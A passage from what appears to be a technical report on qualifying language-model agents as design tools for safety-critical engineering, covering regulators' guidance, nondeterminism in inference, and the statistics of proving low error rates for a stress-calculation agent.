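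The roadmap is a strategy for AI in aviation and contains no procedure for qualifying design tools, but two of its principles would affect the bracket agent. The first is to work within existing rules. This suggests the FAA would judge the agent's strength analysis like any other, by whether experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. The second is to avoid treating AI as a person. The FAA wants accountability to rest with the people who design and develop the system, which supports naming the engineer who ran the agent as the author of a calculation.

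Since then, the FAA has worked through issue papers, in which it and an applicant agree on how to show that a novel design complies with the rules. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs far more computing power. Collins chose the function partly because an error would do little harm, since the function is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

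Collins described to the FAA the network, the conditions it was meant for, the training data, and how the company had collected and prepared that data. It also submitted the results of tests against the requirements. The FAA accepted this as a means of compliance, and the approved issue paper applies to several FAA equipment standards.

The case was favourable because the older algorithm presumably gives a reference answer for any input, so Collins could check the network against it as often as it liked. A bracket agent has the same advantage, because the beam formula gives a reference answer for each bracket. But Collins trained its own network and could describe the training data. An applicant using a general-purpose language model would have to leave most of that part of the file empty.

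The FAA has told its own staff not to cite generative AI as direct evidence for a decision. That instruction does not apply to manufacturers, but it suggests how an FAA engineer would react to a strength report supported only by an agent's answer. The agency was nonetheless showing interest in AI for certification work in November 2026.

### Nuclear regulators

In 2024 the NRC, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. It offers principles but sets no requirements. The regulators suggest considering both the consequences of an AI failure and how much autonomy the AI has, and advise developers to build on established nuclear safety engineering.

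If an agent calculates strength margins for a bracket on a reactor's cooling valve, an error could have serious consequences. How much autonomy the agent has depends on the procedure. It decides very little if a second engineer recalculates every margin from the load report, but if the plant uses the margins without checking them, the agent in effect decides whether the bracket is strong enough.

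The NRC also commissioned a study to find places where its regulatory guides do not account for AI. The study is useful preparation, but a gap in a guide does not change what is allowed. Criterion III still requires an independent check of the bracket's design.

### Medicines and medical devices

Regulators of medicines manufacturing have been the bluntest about language models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its rules on good manufacturing practice, the standards that drug factories must meet. The draft covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

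In critical applications, it would allow only static models, which do not change in use, and only if they are deterministic. It explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models, so a language model would be barred even if its settings were fixed to give the same output for the same input every time. In non-critical work, a factory could still use one if qualified staff were responsible for checking that each output was suitable.

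For the models it allows, the draft has much in common with learning assurance. It calls for a precise description of the intended use, test data independent of the training data, and performance at least as good as that of the process the model replaces.

The draft Annex 22 covers making medicines and would not apply to designing a bracket or even a syringe. It decides whether a model may be used by the type of model and the importance of the task, and human checking can make a model acceptable only for non-critical work. EASA's paragraph on tools, by contrast, lists no forbidden techniques, and full independent verification could be enough however critical the work is. EASA's approach seems better suited to design calculations, because engineers can usually recalculate a margin before anything is built, while a factory may have to decide at once whether to release a batch. Consultation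 on the Annex 22 draft closed in October 2025, and a manufacturer should work from the final wording, which may differ.

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), completed in September 2025, comes closer to tool qualification. Medical device makers are legally required to validate the software they use in production and in their quality systems, and the guidance explains how to match the effort to the risk. The manufacturer identifies what the software is for, considers whether a failure could foreseeably endanger patients, and chooses tests and records to suit. Design controls are part of a device maker's quality system, so there is a good argument that the duty extends to an agent that writes design calculations. However, the guidance was not written with such agents in mind, and a manufacturer would have to work out for itself what validation should involve.

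The FDA also published guidance in 2023 on the credibility of computer models used for simulations in device applications. It covers models based on physics, such as a finite element model of a stent, but not models based purely on machine learning. If an agent builds the finite element model, the guidance applies to the model but has no separate test for the agent that chose the supports, loads and material data.

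In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on using AI to produce evidence for regulatory decisions about medicines. Its method of assessing risk is much like that of ASME's V&V 40. The guidance does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs, which is the pharmaceutical industry's closest equivalent to design.

### Which documents bind, and which cover design tools

| Document | Status | Does it bind a manufacturer? | Does it cover AI design tools? |
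|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, November 2025 | No, not as a proposal | Sets general AI specifications; a second proposal is to apply them to each area |
| EASA, concept paper Issue 03 | Proposed, June 2026 | No, but EASA can use such guidance in individual projects | Brings language models into scope; EASA handles tools separately |
| EASA, paper for Asia-Pacific directors | September 2026 | No | Yes, in one paragraph |
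| ED-324/ARP6983 | Publication planned for the end of 2026 | No, unless a project adopts it | No, it is for products containing AI |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, 2024 | No | No |
| FAA issue paper for Collins | Approved | Only as an agreed means of compliance for that function | No |
| NRC, ONR and CNSC joint paper | Principles, 2024 | No | Only through general principles |
| EU Annex 22 | Draft, July 2025 | Not as a draft | No, it covers medicines manufacturing |
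| FDA guidance on production and quality-system software | Final, September 2025 | No, but the underlying duty to validate does | Arguably, as quality-system software |
| FDA guidance on simulation credibility | Final, 2023 | No | Covers the physics model, not the agent that builds it |

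## Which assurance assumptions a language model breaks

Every safety argument relies on assumptions. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, rewrote DO-178C and DO-330 as explicit arguments. It defines an assumption as a statement that the case relies on but doesn't support. For example, an argument that engineers have eliminated every identified hazard may assume that they identified every credible hazard.

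The rules on tools rest on the assumptions that someone can write down what a tool should do, that its developer can show how it works, and that the installed version is the one somebody assessed. They also rest on the assumptions that the tool treats similar inputs alike, that its bugs stay in the same places, and that it gives the same answer when the same input is repeated. These assumptions hold so well for conventional programs that few engineers think about them. A language model weakens all six, though some are much easier to repair than others.

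### A complete specification

A test compares what a tool did with what it should have done, so the tester needs a specification that gives the right answer. Under DO-330, the tool operational requirements provide that specification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018) explains that these requirements must be sufficient and correct for the process the tool takes over.

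A page of requirements is enough to specify a process like "multiply the force by the arm and divide by the section modulus". But the bracket agent's process includes reading a load report as an experienced stress engineer would, and nobody has written down everything that engineer knows. One supplier may deliver loads with the factor already included. "Design load" may mean a limit load in one department and an ultimate load in another. The requirement "classify each load correctly" covers these cases but doesn't help a tester decide the hard ones. More specific rules are easy to test, but the correct answer is undefined wherever the author forgot to write a rule.

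A language model does far more than any specification describes. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* explains that DO-178C treats code that no requirement explains as a problem, even if it works correctly. The paper also quotes an EASA report on neural networks, in which "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Engineers can state a requirement and measure how often the model meets it, but they can't identify the part of the model that implements it.

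The model's output is easier to specify than how it should read a document. A user could require every load to come with a status, a page number and the exact words that support the status. Pothon notes that DO-330 lets a developer define one general response to abnormal conditions without listing each failure, provided that extra tests show it works. A conventional program around the model could therefore write a force cap only when all of those fields were filled, but it would still accept a wrong status with a plausible quotation.

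### A record of how the developer built it

Tests cover only a sample of possible inputs. Design records help engineers judge the rest, because they show which inputs take the same path through the code and which parts no test has reached.

Vendors of commercial tools often supply these records. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that a vendor's tool is only "qualifiable", since some DO-330 objectives depend on the customer's project, but AdaCore does offer qualification material with its own product. A language-model supplier could not do the same, because it lacks a traceable design and much of the data evidence needed for learning assurance.

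Otten and colleagues point out that engineers must be able to trace and justify every design decision, but language models reveal little about their reasoning or sources. An agent can explain its own work, but that explanation is another output that someone has to check.

According to Pothon, DO-330 allows a project that can't obtain the developer's data for TQL-4 to qualify a checking tool at TQL-5 instead and claim credit only for what the tool checks directly. This option isn't available for a tool that writes into the product.

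A better fix is to take the agent out of the routine calculation. The agent could write a short bracket program once, and engineers could review every line, test the program, freeze it and use it for later brackets. How the model was built would then matter little, because the reviewers could examine its code as they would a new colleague's. This would also avoid most of the problems below, but only for work that fits into a fixed program, which excludes reading an unfamiliar load report.

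### Similar inputs, similar outputs

Nobody can test a program that calculates stress in a beam at every force. Testers divide the inputs into classes, such as all forces up to 20,000 N, and test a few cases to represent each class. This works because the program follows the same instructions throughout the class. If 4,000 N gives a stress of 200 MPa, 4,100 N will give 205 MPa. The result can jump where the code has a branch, but testers can find the branches by reading the code.

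A language model has no branches that testers can read. Otten and colleagues describe "prompt brittleness", in which a small change in wording causes a large and often unintuitive change in the output. A model might read "limit load: 4,000 N" correctly but misread "4,000 N (limit, see note 3)", and a test of only the first wording would miss the error.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models ran as agents on customer-service requests and general research tasks, with each instruction reworded in five ways that kept its meaning. Some models were much more sensitive to the rewording than others, and the newest were generally only a little better. Most of the agents still performed well when tool calls failed, fields were renamed or date formats changed. These results suggest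 that an agent is safer reading loads from a structured data file than from paragraphs of text, although neither task involved engineering.

The study's score, which divides the success rate on the reworded tasks by the success rate on the originals, can hide changes that matter to a tester. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 brackets right. After rewording, it gets five of those wrong but gets five right that it had previously got wrong. The score is a perfect 1, although ten results have changed.

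Besides requiring one template for load reports, a company can have the agent process each report several times, with the rows reordered or the instructions reworded, and send any disagreement to an engineer. This catches readings that depend on row order or wording, but not errors that the model makes the same way in every version.

### Faults that stay put

DO-330's review of known problems works for conventional programs because users can avoid what triggers a bug. The vendor can later change a few lines of code and rerun the old tests to show that nothing else has changed.

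A language-model supplier can't remove a single misreading in the same way. It has to train the model further, which may change answers that were right. The user can add an instruction such as "check the footnotes for the load status", but that instruction becomes part of the input to every later calculation and may cause errors in some that the tool used to get right.

A list of faults would matter less if the agent could recognise its own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents to rate their confidence after each task, then evaluated the ratings for calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how well confidence matches success overall. *Discrimination* is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that gets 90 per cent of its brackets right and always reports 90 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't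 help anyone find the wrong brackets.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has mostly improved in customer service but not in general research, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to check a bracket more closely, but the check is still needed when confidence is high.

Some failures also do far more harm than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole run as well as the final result. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall score because an average would hide the rare severe ones. In their customer-service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. For the bracket, the nearest equivalent would be a wrong number in an otherwise orderly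 report.

Users can still assign a check to each kind of fault, as carmakers can under ISO 26262, but they have to run every check on every bracket.

### The same answer twice

Whether or not DO-178C still requires repeatable tools, engineers want them, partly so that a reviewer can reproduce a calculation from its record.

Language models often vary on purpose. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. According to Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, it gives a score to every token in a vocabulary that typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands. The software turns these scores into probabilities and may then draw the next token at random. A setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how much the scores matter. For a token with score z, the usual formula is

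probability = e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens).

Suppose the agent is about to write the status of the 4,000 N load, and the only likely tokens are "limit", with a score of 2, and "ultimate", with a score of 1. The agent writes "limit" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, which here is "limit".

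The random draws come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, or *seed*. If the seed and everything else stay the same, even sampled output is repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this option to SGLang, an open program for running language models. Customers of hosted models may have less control. Rabanser and colleagues had to leave the reasoning models at their suppliers' default settings because those models don't let users set a temperature.

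### Why the answer can change at temperature zero

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in language models, which keep more digits but do an enormous number of additions for every token.

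Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the same input can give different outputs mainly because the server's batch size changes. The server processes requests from different users together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the processors divide up each sum. The common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor (GPU) gives identical results every time.

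*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers. When one request is running, two processors share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests are running, each processor takes whole requests and adds a, b, c and d in order. The answer an engineer gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is, which the engineer can neither see nor control.

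The rounding usually makes no difference, because one token scores well above the rest. If two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then builds the rest of its answer on that token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but they had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

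Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so that difference was harmless. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious effect, in which changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5 per cent).

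### What repeatability costs

The direct fix is to make the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The fix slows the server down, because no single order is fastest for every batch.

Later methods try to reduce that overhead. Gond and colleagues let the server run normally, then recheck short stretches of output in a fixed arrangement and regenerate the text from any mismatch onward. More than half of the requests need no regeneration. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. Xin and colleagues keep many of the fast routines but fix in advance the few choices the server would otherwise base on the batch.

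| Source | Date | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | September 2025 | A job that took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one |
| LMSYS | September 2025 | 34 per cent slower on average |
| Gond and colleagues | January 2026 | Up to 56 per cent less output per second with SGLang's own repeatable mode; with the new method, the cost depends on how many requests need repeatability |
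| Zhao and colleagues | August 2026 | Up to 74 per cent less output per second with a fixed order of addition; the new method produces 15 to 324 per cent more than that |
| Xin and colleagues | November 2026 | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for built-in repeatable modes |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and workloads differ. But the method is no longer limited to small models. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V4 as an example of fully repeatable output at frontier scale.

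A stress office could accept even the older figures. If a bracket takes an agent 20 minutes, doubling the time would matter little in a project that lasts years. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) raises the question of which parts of a system have to be deterministic to meet a given requirement. Here, it might be only the runs that go into the certification record. Control over the model is a bigger obstacle than speed. The office can switch on a repeatable mode if it runs the model itself, but otherwise it depends on the supplier to offer one.

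A repeatable language model also doesn't guarantee a repeatable agent. Hydari and Iqbal list other sources of variation, including live databases, the clock, timeouts and retries. Even with a fixed seed, the bracket's finite element analysis, with 2.5 mm elements, could exceed its time limit because the computer is busy. The agent might then retry with 10 mm elements and report a margin of +0.02 instead of −0.09.

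### Repeatably wrong

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low consistency in all 15 models, even with the temperature at zero where they could set it. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, which is reasonable because the researchers measure accuracy separately. An agent that leaves out the safety factor every time therefore gets a perfect consistency score.

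Making an agent repeatable can hide a warning. Suppose the model gives "ultimate" a probability of 55 per cent and "limit" 45 per cent, and "limit" is correct. At temperature zero, the agent writes "ultimate" and reports +0.35 in every run. At a temperature of 1, the chance of ten independent runs all matching is only about 0.3 per cent, and any disagreement would give the engineer a reason to open the load report.

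This works only when the model is unsure. If it gives the wrong word a probability of 99 per cent, all ten runs will give that word about nine times out of ten. If an office ran the agent with ten different seeds and recorded each one, the runs would vary, and anyone could replay them later on the same set-up.

Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs. Adding a blank line to the load report creates a new input, and the model may respond differently. Fixing the seed and the order of addition therefore does not make one test case representative of a class of inputs.

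### The version that somebody assessed

Evidence about one version of a tool may not hold for the next. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, the deciding question under DO-330 is whether a change, however small it looks, affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objectives.

Keeping a tool qualified as it changes is hard even with conventional tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses mathematical methods to find errors in code, warns that any release that changes the program's capabilities may need requalification. Its developers can compare the old and new code, but after a language model has been trained further, nobody can tell from its parameters which load reports it will now read differently, so the cautious course is to repeat the whole assessment.

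With a hosted model, a company may not even know when to do so. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check that works in principle. If the model, software, hardware and the order in which numbers are added are all fixed, a customer could rerun a request and look for an exact match. But the customer would need its own copy of the model, and providers often use different hardware and their own software, so the results may not match even when the provider is honest.

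The same model can behave differently on another machine. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that the number and type of GPUs can change the output at temperature zero. Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to one hardware architecture, software version, number format and way of dividing the model across GPUs. Replacing a GPU with one of a different type is therefore a change to the tool.

The agent's standing instructions are part of the tool as well. If someone replaces "apply the required safety factor" with "apply a safety factor if the load report asks for one", the agent may start omitting the factor from limit loads. The documents it can search also matter. Adding one old memo to the company library could push the right page out of the search results, and the model would then work from different text although nobody had touched the model or its instructions. (The load report is different, because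 it is an input to the design, and design control already covers its revisions.)

Running a frozen model with published weights in-house avoids unannounced changes and retirements. However, the best such models are some months behind the strongest hosted ones in capability, and a frozen model falls further behind throughout the project.

How much this matters depends on the agent's task. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose substantially, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. If a conventional program does the arithmetic and the model only reads documents, an older model may be good enough. The company can test this by running the older and newer models on its own load reports.

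The table below adapts Hydari and Iqbal's list of the places where an agent can vary, and adds details of the server from Xin and colleagues. A company would need at least this information to reproduce a bracket calculation a year later.

| Part of the agent | What to freeze | What to log in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Parameters, vocabulary, number format | A digital fingerprint of the files |
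| Server | Software build, GPU type and number, settings that fix the order of addition | The set-up in use |
| Sampling | Temperature and related settings | The seed |
| Instructions | Standing prompt, tool descriptions, report template | The exact text sent to the model at each step |
| Documents and memory | Search software, document library, saved notes | Every passage retrieved, with its revision |
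| Control program | Rules for reading the model's output, retries, time limits | Every retry, timeout and rejected output |
| Solvers and databases | Program versions, a snapshot of the data | Every call and the result it returned |
| The job itself | Revisions of the load report and drawing | Output files, human edits and approvals |

The log is worth keeping even if the model is hosted and nobody can freeze it. If a margin turns out to be wrong, engineers can check the log to see whether the agent misread the load report or passed the wrong factor to the beam program. They can also rerun the conventional steps from the recorded inputs.

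### Engineers and solvers are fallible too

Many engineers would object that this sets a standard nobody else meets. Conventional solvers have bugs and more settings than anyone could test in combination, and people make mistakes, yet industry uses both under controls. Thomas and Wagner compare the safeguards for language models with those for traditional engineering automation, and warn against both rejecting the models without good reason and relying on them too much.

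Some parallel solvers, like language models, add numbers in a varying order, so a stress might come out as 200.0000001 MPa in one run and 200.0000002 MPa in the next, but the bracket's margin is −0.10 either way. In a language model, an equally small difference can change "limit" to "ultimate", which changes the margin from −0.10 to +0.35. Some conventional simulations, such as those of car crashes, also magnify small differences, but analysts know which kinds do this and can run several variants. With an agent, any sentence in the load report might be one where a small difference changes the result.

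The comparison with people is stronger, because an engineer breaks all six assumptions. Nobody has a complete specification of a stress engineer or a record of how the engineer's judgement developed. Engineers may respond differently when the same facts are worded differently, make mistakes that nobody has listed, and change with experience or fatigue.

Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgements. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence from examinations, including a study of 28 computing graders who shared a marking guide. They hardly agreed with one another, and were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In one set of British medical examinations, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Engineers probably agree more often, because a stress calculation leaves much less room for opinion than an exam answer,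 but interpreting an ambiguous line in a load report still takes judgement.

The six broken assumptions don't justify banning agents from design work, because industry never relied on those assumptions for people. It relies on training, procedures and a second person who checks the calculations. If an agent is like an engineer, it should be treated the same way, with someone checking every calculation it produces. Qualification would remove that check, and no company would let an engineer's calculations for a safety-critical part go unchecked. The comparison therefore supports using agents under review, but not qualifying them.

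An agent also differs from a human engineer in ways that affect the review. Two engineers who read the same load report have different habits, so the second has a fair chance of catching what the first missed. Copies of one model, including those used by other companies, are much more likely to make the same mistake. An agent can also produce several hundred calculations overnight, far more than a reviewer used to one colleague's output could check properly. An engineer who has missed a footnote will probably look for footnotes afterwards, but a frozen agent won't unless someone changes its instructions or lets it keep notes, and either change creates a new version to assess.

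In other respects an agent is easier to control than a person. In a few days, a company could test an agent on 5,000 old load reports, measure its errors by type, and keep a complete record of each step. It could repeat the test whenever the agent changes, whereas no company could test a new engineer this way after every training course. The reliability the company should demand depends on what happens to the output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone.

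## What error rates have been measured, and what testing can prove

A stress office with an archive of old load reports can run its agent on them and count the wrong margins. Getting 100 brackets right would not prove that the agent's error rate is zero, because an agent that gets one bracket in fifty wrong would still produce 100 correct margins in a row 13 per cent of the time. A short formula gives how many cases are needed to rule out a given error rate.

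### A test with no failures

If the agent gets each bracket wrong independently with probability p, the chance of n correct brackets in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Engineers often ask for 95 per cent confidence. They choose n so that an agent with an error rate of p or higher has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For an error rate of 1 per cent, this gives −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the test needs 299 cases without a failure. For 0.1 per cent it needs 2,995. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the approximation that n cases without a failure show that the error rate is below about 3/n.

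Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that after a program has run for a period without failing, an observer with no earlier opinion of it should expect only an even chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing. By the same reasoning, an office whose agent has just passed 299 cases should expect an even chance of at least one error in the next 299.

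The test also rejects many good agents. An agent with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, half of what the test is meant to allow, has a 78 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 299 cases. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, an agent could get only about one bracket in 2,800 wrong.

A company can allow for a failure or two by testing more cases. These are the numbers for 95 per cent confidence:

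| Error rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The company has to choose the column before testing starts. If it plans for 299 cases, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473, an agent with an error rate of 1 per cent gets two chances to pass, and will pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

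### What the figure depends on

Tan names three conditions for this kind of statistical evidence, and each is harder to meet than it looks. They are a fixed configuration, a recurring population of cases, and trustworthy reference answers.

The agent has to stay the same during and after the test. After a failure, engineers will want to fix the cause, perhaps by adding "check the footnotes" to the agent's instructions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure. The count of failure-free cases therefore goes back to zero after a fix, as it does when the supplier changes the model. The old cases also lose much of their value, because the engineers have adjusted the agent to them. An archive of 5,000 reports is enough for sixteen fresh tests of 299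 cases each, and a team that revises its agent every month would use them up in less than a year and a half.

A good record with earlier versions adds only a little confidence in a new one. Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the expected chance that a method will succeed next time, if it has succeeded n times out of n and the observer knows nothing else. If ten versions of an agent had all met the target, the eleventh would have a chance of 11/12, or about 92 per cent, of meeting it.

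The test cases also have to resemble real use. An archive usually holds the final revision of each load report, after somebody has cleared up the confusing lines, but the agent will receive the first revision. And 299 loads from one report amount to far fewer than 299 independent cases, because the same author wrote them all in the same format. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody can yet convert a figure from one environment to another. A supplier's test on other companies' reports therefore cannot replace a test on the office's own reports.

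Even a representative test measures only the average error rate. Suppose one load report in a thousand gives the load status in a footnote, and the agent misreads all of these. A test of 299 reports has a 74 per cent chance of containing none, and the conclusion that the overall error rate is below 1 per cent will be correct. But a new supplier may put the status in a footnote every time, and the agent would then misread every report from that supplier.

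The test also needs a trusted answer for each case. If one archived margin in 200 is wrong, a set of 299 will probably contain one or two wrong answers, which would make a perfect agent seem to fail. If the agent makes the same mistake as the engineer who wrote the archived calculation, its wrong answer will pass. Years of use, which ISO 26262 accepts as a source of confidence, have the same weakness, because wrong answers that nobody notices are counted as right.

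Establishing the right answers will probably take longer than running the agent. At 20 minutes each, 2,995 runs would take 40 computers about a day. If an engineer needs an hour to confirm each answer, confirming them all would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work.

### Errors over many steps

An agent's calculation involves many steps, and a high success rate on each can still give a poor result overall. If a job has 20 steps, each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole job is right

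0.99²⁰ = 0.82,

or 82 per cent of the time. To get the whole job right 99 per cent of the time, each step may fail only once in about 2,000 attempts.

Errors are rarely independent, though. The failure rate for the whole job could be as low as 1 per cent if all 20 steps tend to fail on the same few confusing reports, or as high as 20 per cent if no two steps ever fail on the same report. An agent may also notice and repair an early mistake, which these figures don't account for. Testing whole jobs is therefore simpler. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 299 complete runs, while showing the necessary rate for individual steps takes about 6,000 cases for each of the 20 steps.

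The same multiplication applies across results. If an agent writes 200 force caps into a parameter file and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that the whole file is right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

The best-known limits on reliability testing come from work on software that controls aircraft and reactors, where the targets are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems in airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. Without strong earlier reasons to trust a program, an observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of another billion failure-free hours.

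In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long testing would take, on average, to reveal the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would take more than a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

One way engineers have tried to get round this is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli try this on an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as its developers removed bugs. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures appear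 first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and failed independently, the vote would correct nearly all errors. But engineers can't confirm independence by testing either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

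According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. But another part of the standard states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

Structural engineers can use one severe test to cover many milder loads, because a bracket that holds 6,000 N will also hold 4,000 N. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning relies on continuity and on a known source of stress, and software usually has neither. A language model that solves a hard problem in plate theory may still misread a simple table, so its results on difficult examinations are poor evidence of how well it does routine work.

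### A lower target for checked output

None of this rules out useful tests of the bracket agent. Flight-control software may process ten inputs a second for years, with nobody able to correct a wrong output in time. An agent in a stress office might produce a few hundred calculations a year. Butler and Finelli show how much this matters. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to reach their target, but one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days. They set such slow systems aside because their subject is real-time control, but design calculations are closer to that exception. (The bracket agent takes 20 minutes per test, so it gains much less from being slow.)

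Somebody can check a design calculation before anyone relies on it. If the agent gets one calculation in 100 wrong and the check misses one wrong result in 100, then one calculation in 10,000 will contain an undetected error. To show an error rate that low for an unchecked agent, testers would need 29,956 cases without a failure. To show a rate of 1 per cent for both the agent and the check, they would need 299 cases for each without a failure, which would give at least 90 per cent confidence that both figures hold.

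However, the 299 cases for testing the check must all be wrong calculations, and an agent that errs once in 100 brackets needs about 29,900 runs to produce them. In practice, engineers would have to plant the errors, as they could to support an automotive detection rating. If the check tends to miss the kind of mistake the agent makes, multiplying the agent's error rate by the check's miss rate gives a far too optimistic result.

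### Finite element and structural analysis

Most published experiments on engineering agents are too small to show even that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The GKN agent caught all four changes in its loads in all ten runs, but ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent, and all ten were on the same task.

Hamdi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on current models. They tested 15 models on 17 finite element programming tasks, covering problems such as thin plates in bending, metal that has begun to yield, and vibrating solids. Each model tried each task five times. A program counted as correct only if its results agreed with those of a reference program on every prepared input. In a separate track, the models wrote tests, which had to accept the correct program and reject deliberately faulty ones.

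A model's skill at writing correct programs is a poor guide to its skill at writing tests for them. When models could not run their code, the best one wrote a correct program in 87.1 per cent of trials. Its tests worked only 49.9 per cent of the time, while the best model at writing tests reached 82.6 per cent.

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code as agents. They report two measures for sets of three attempts:

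| Set-up | At least one of three correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no code execution | 90.6 per cent | 65.9 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 as an agent | 96.5 per cent | 77.1 per cent |
| Separate coder and tester agents | 97.6 per cent | 88.8 per cent |

The two measures can differ widely. An agent that solves a task in three trials out of five scores 100 per cent on the first and 10 per cent on the second. The second matters more for a stress office, because three different margins for the same bracket are of little use to an engineer who can't tell which one is correct.

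In 70.3 per cent of the 249 failed runs the researchers examined, the agents relied on generic consistency checks. For the bracket, such a check might confirm that the force at the fixing balances the 4,000 N at the other end. It would pass whether or not the agent had applied the safety factor.

The tasks came with detailed descriptions of the equations, inputs and required behaviour, so they did not test whether a model can read a load report and choose a method. There were also only 17 tasks, and even a perfect score on 17 tasks drawn at random would show only that a model fails on fewer than 16 per cent of such tasks. Repeating each task five times shows how consistent the model is, but not how well it would do on other tasks.

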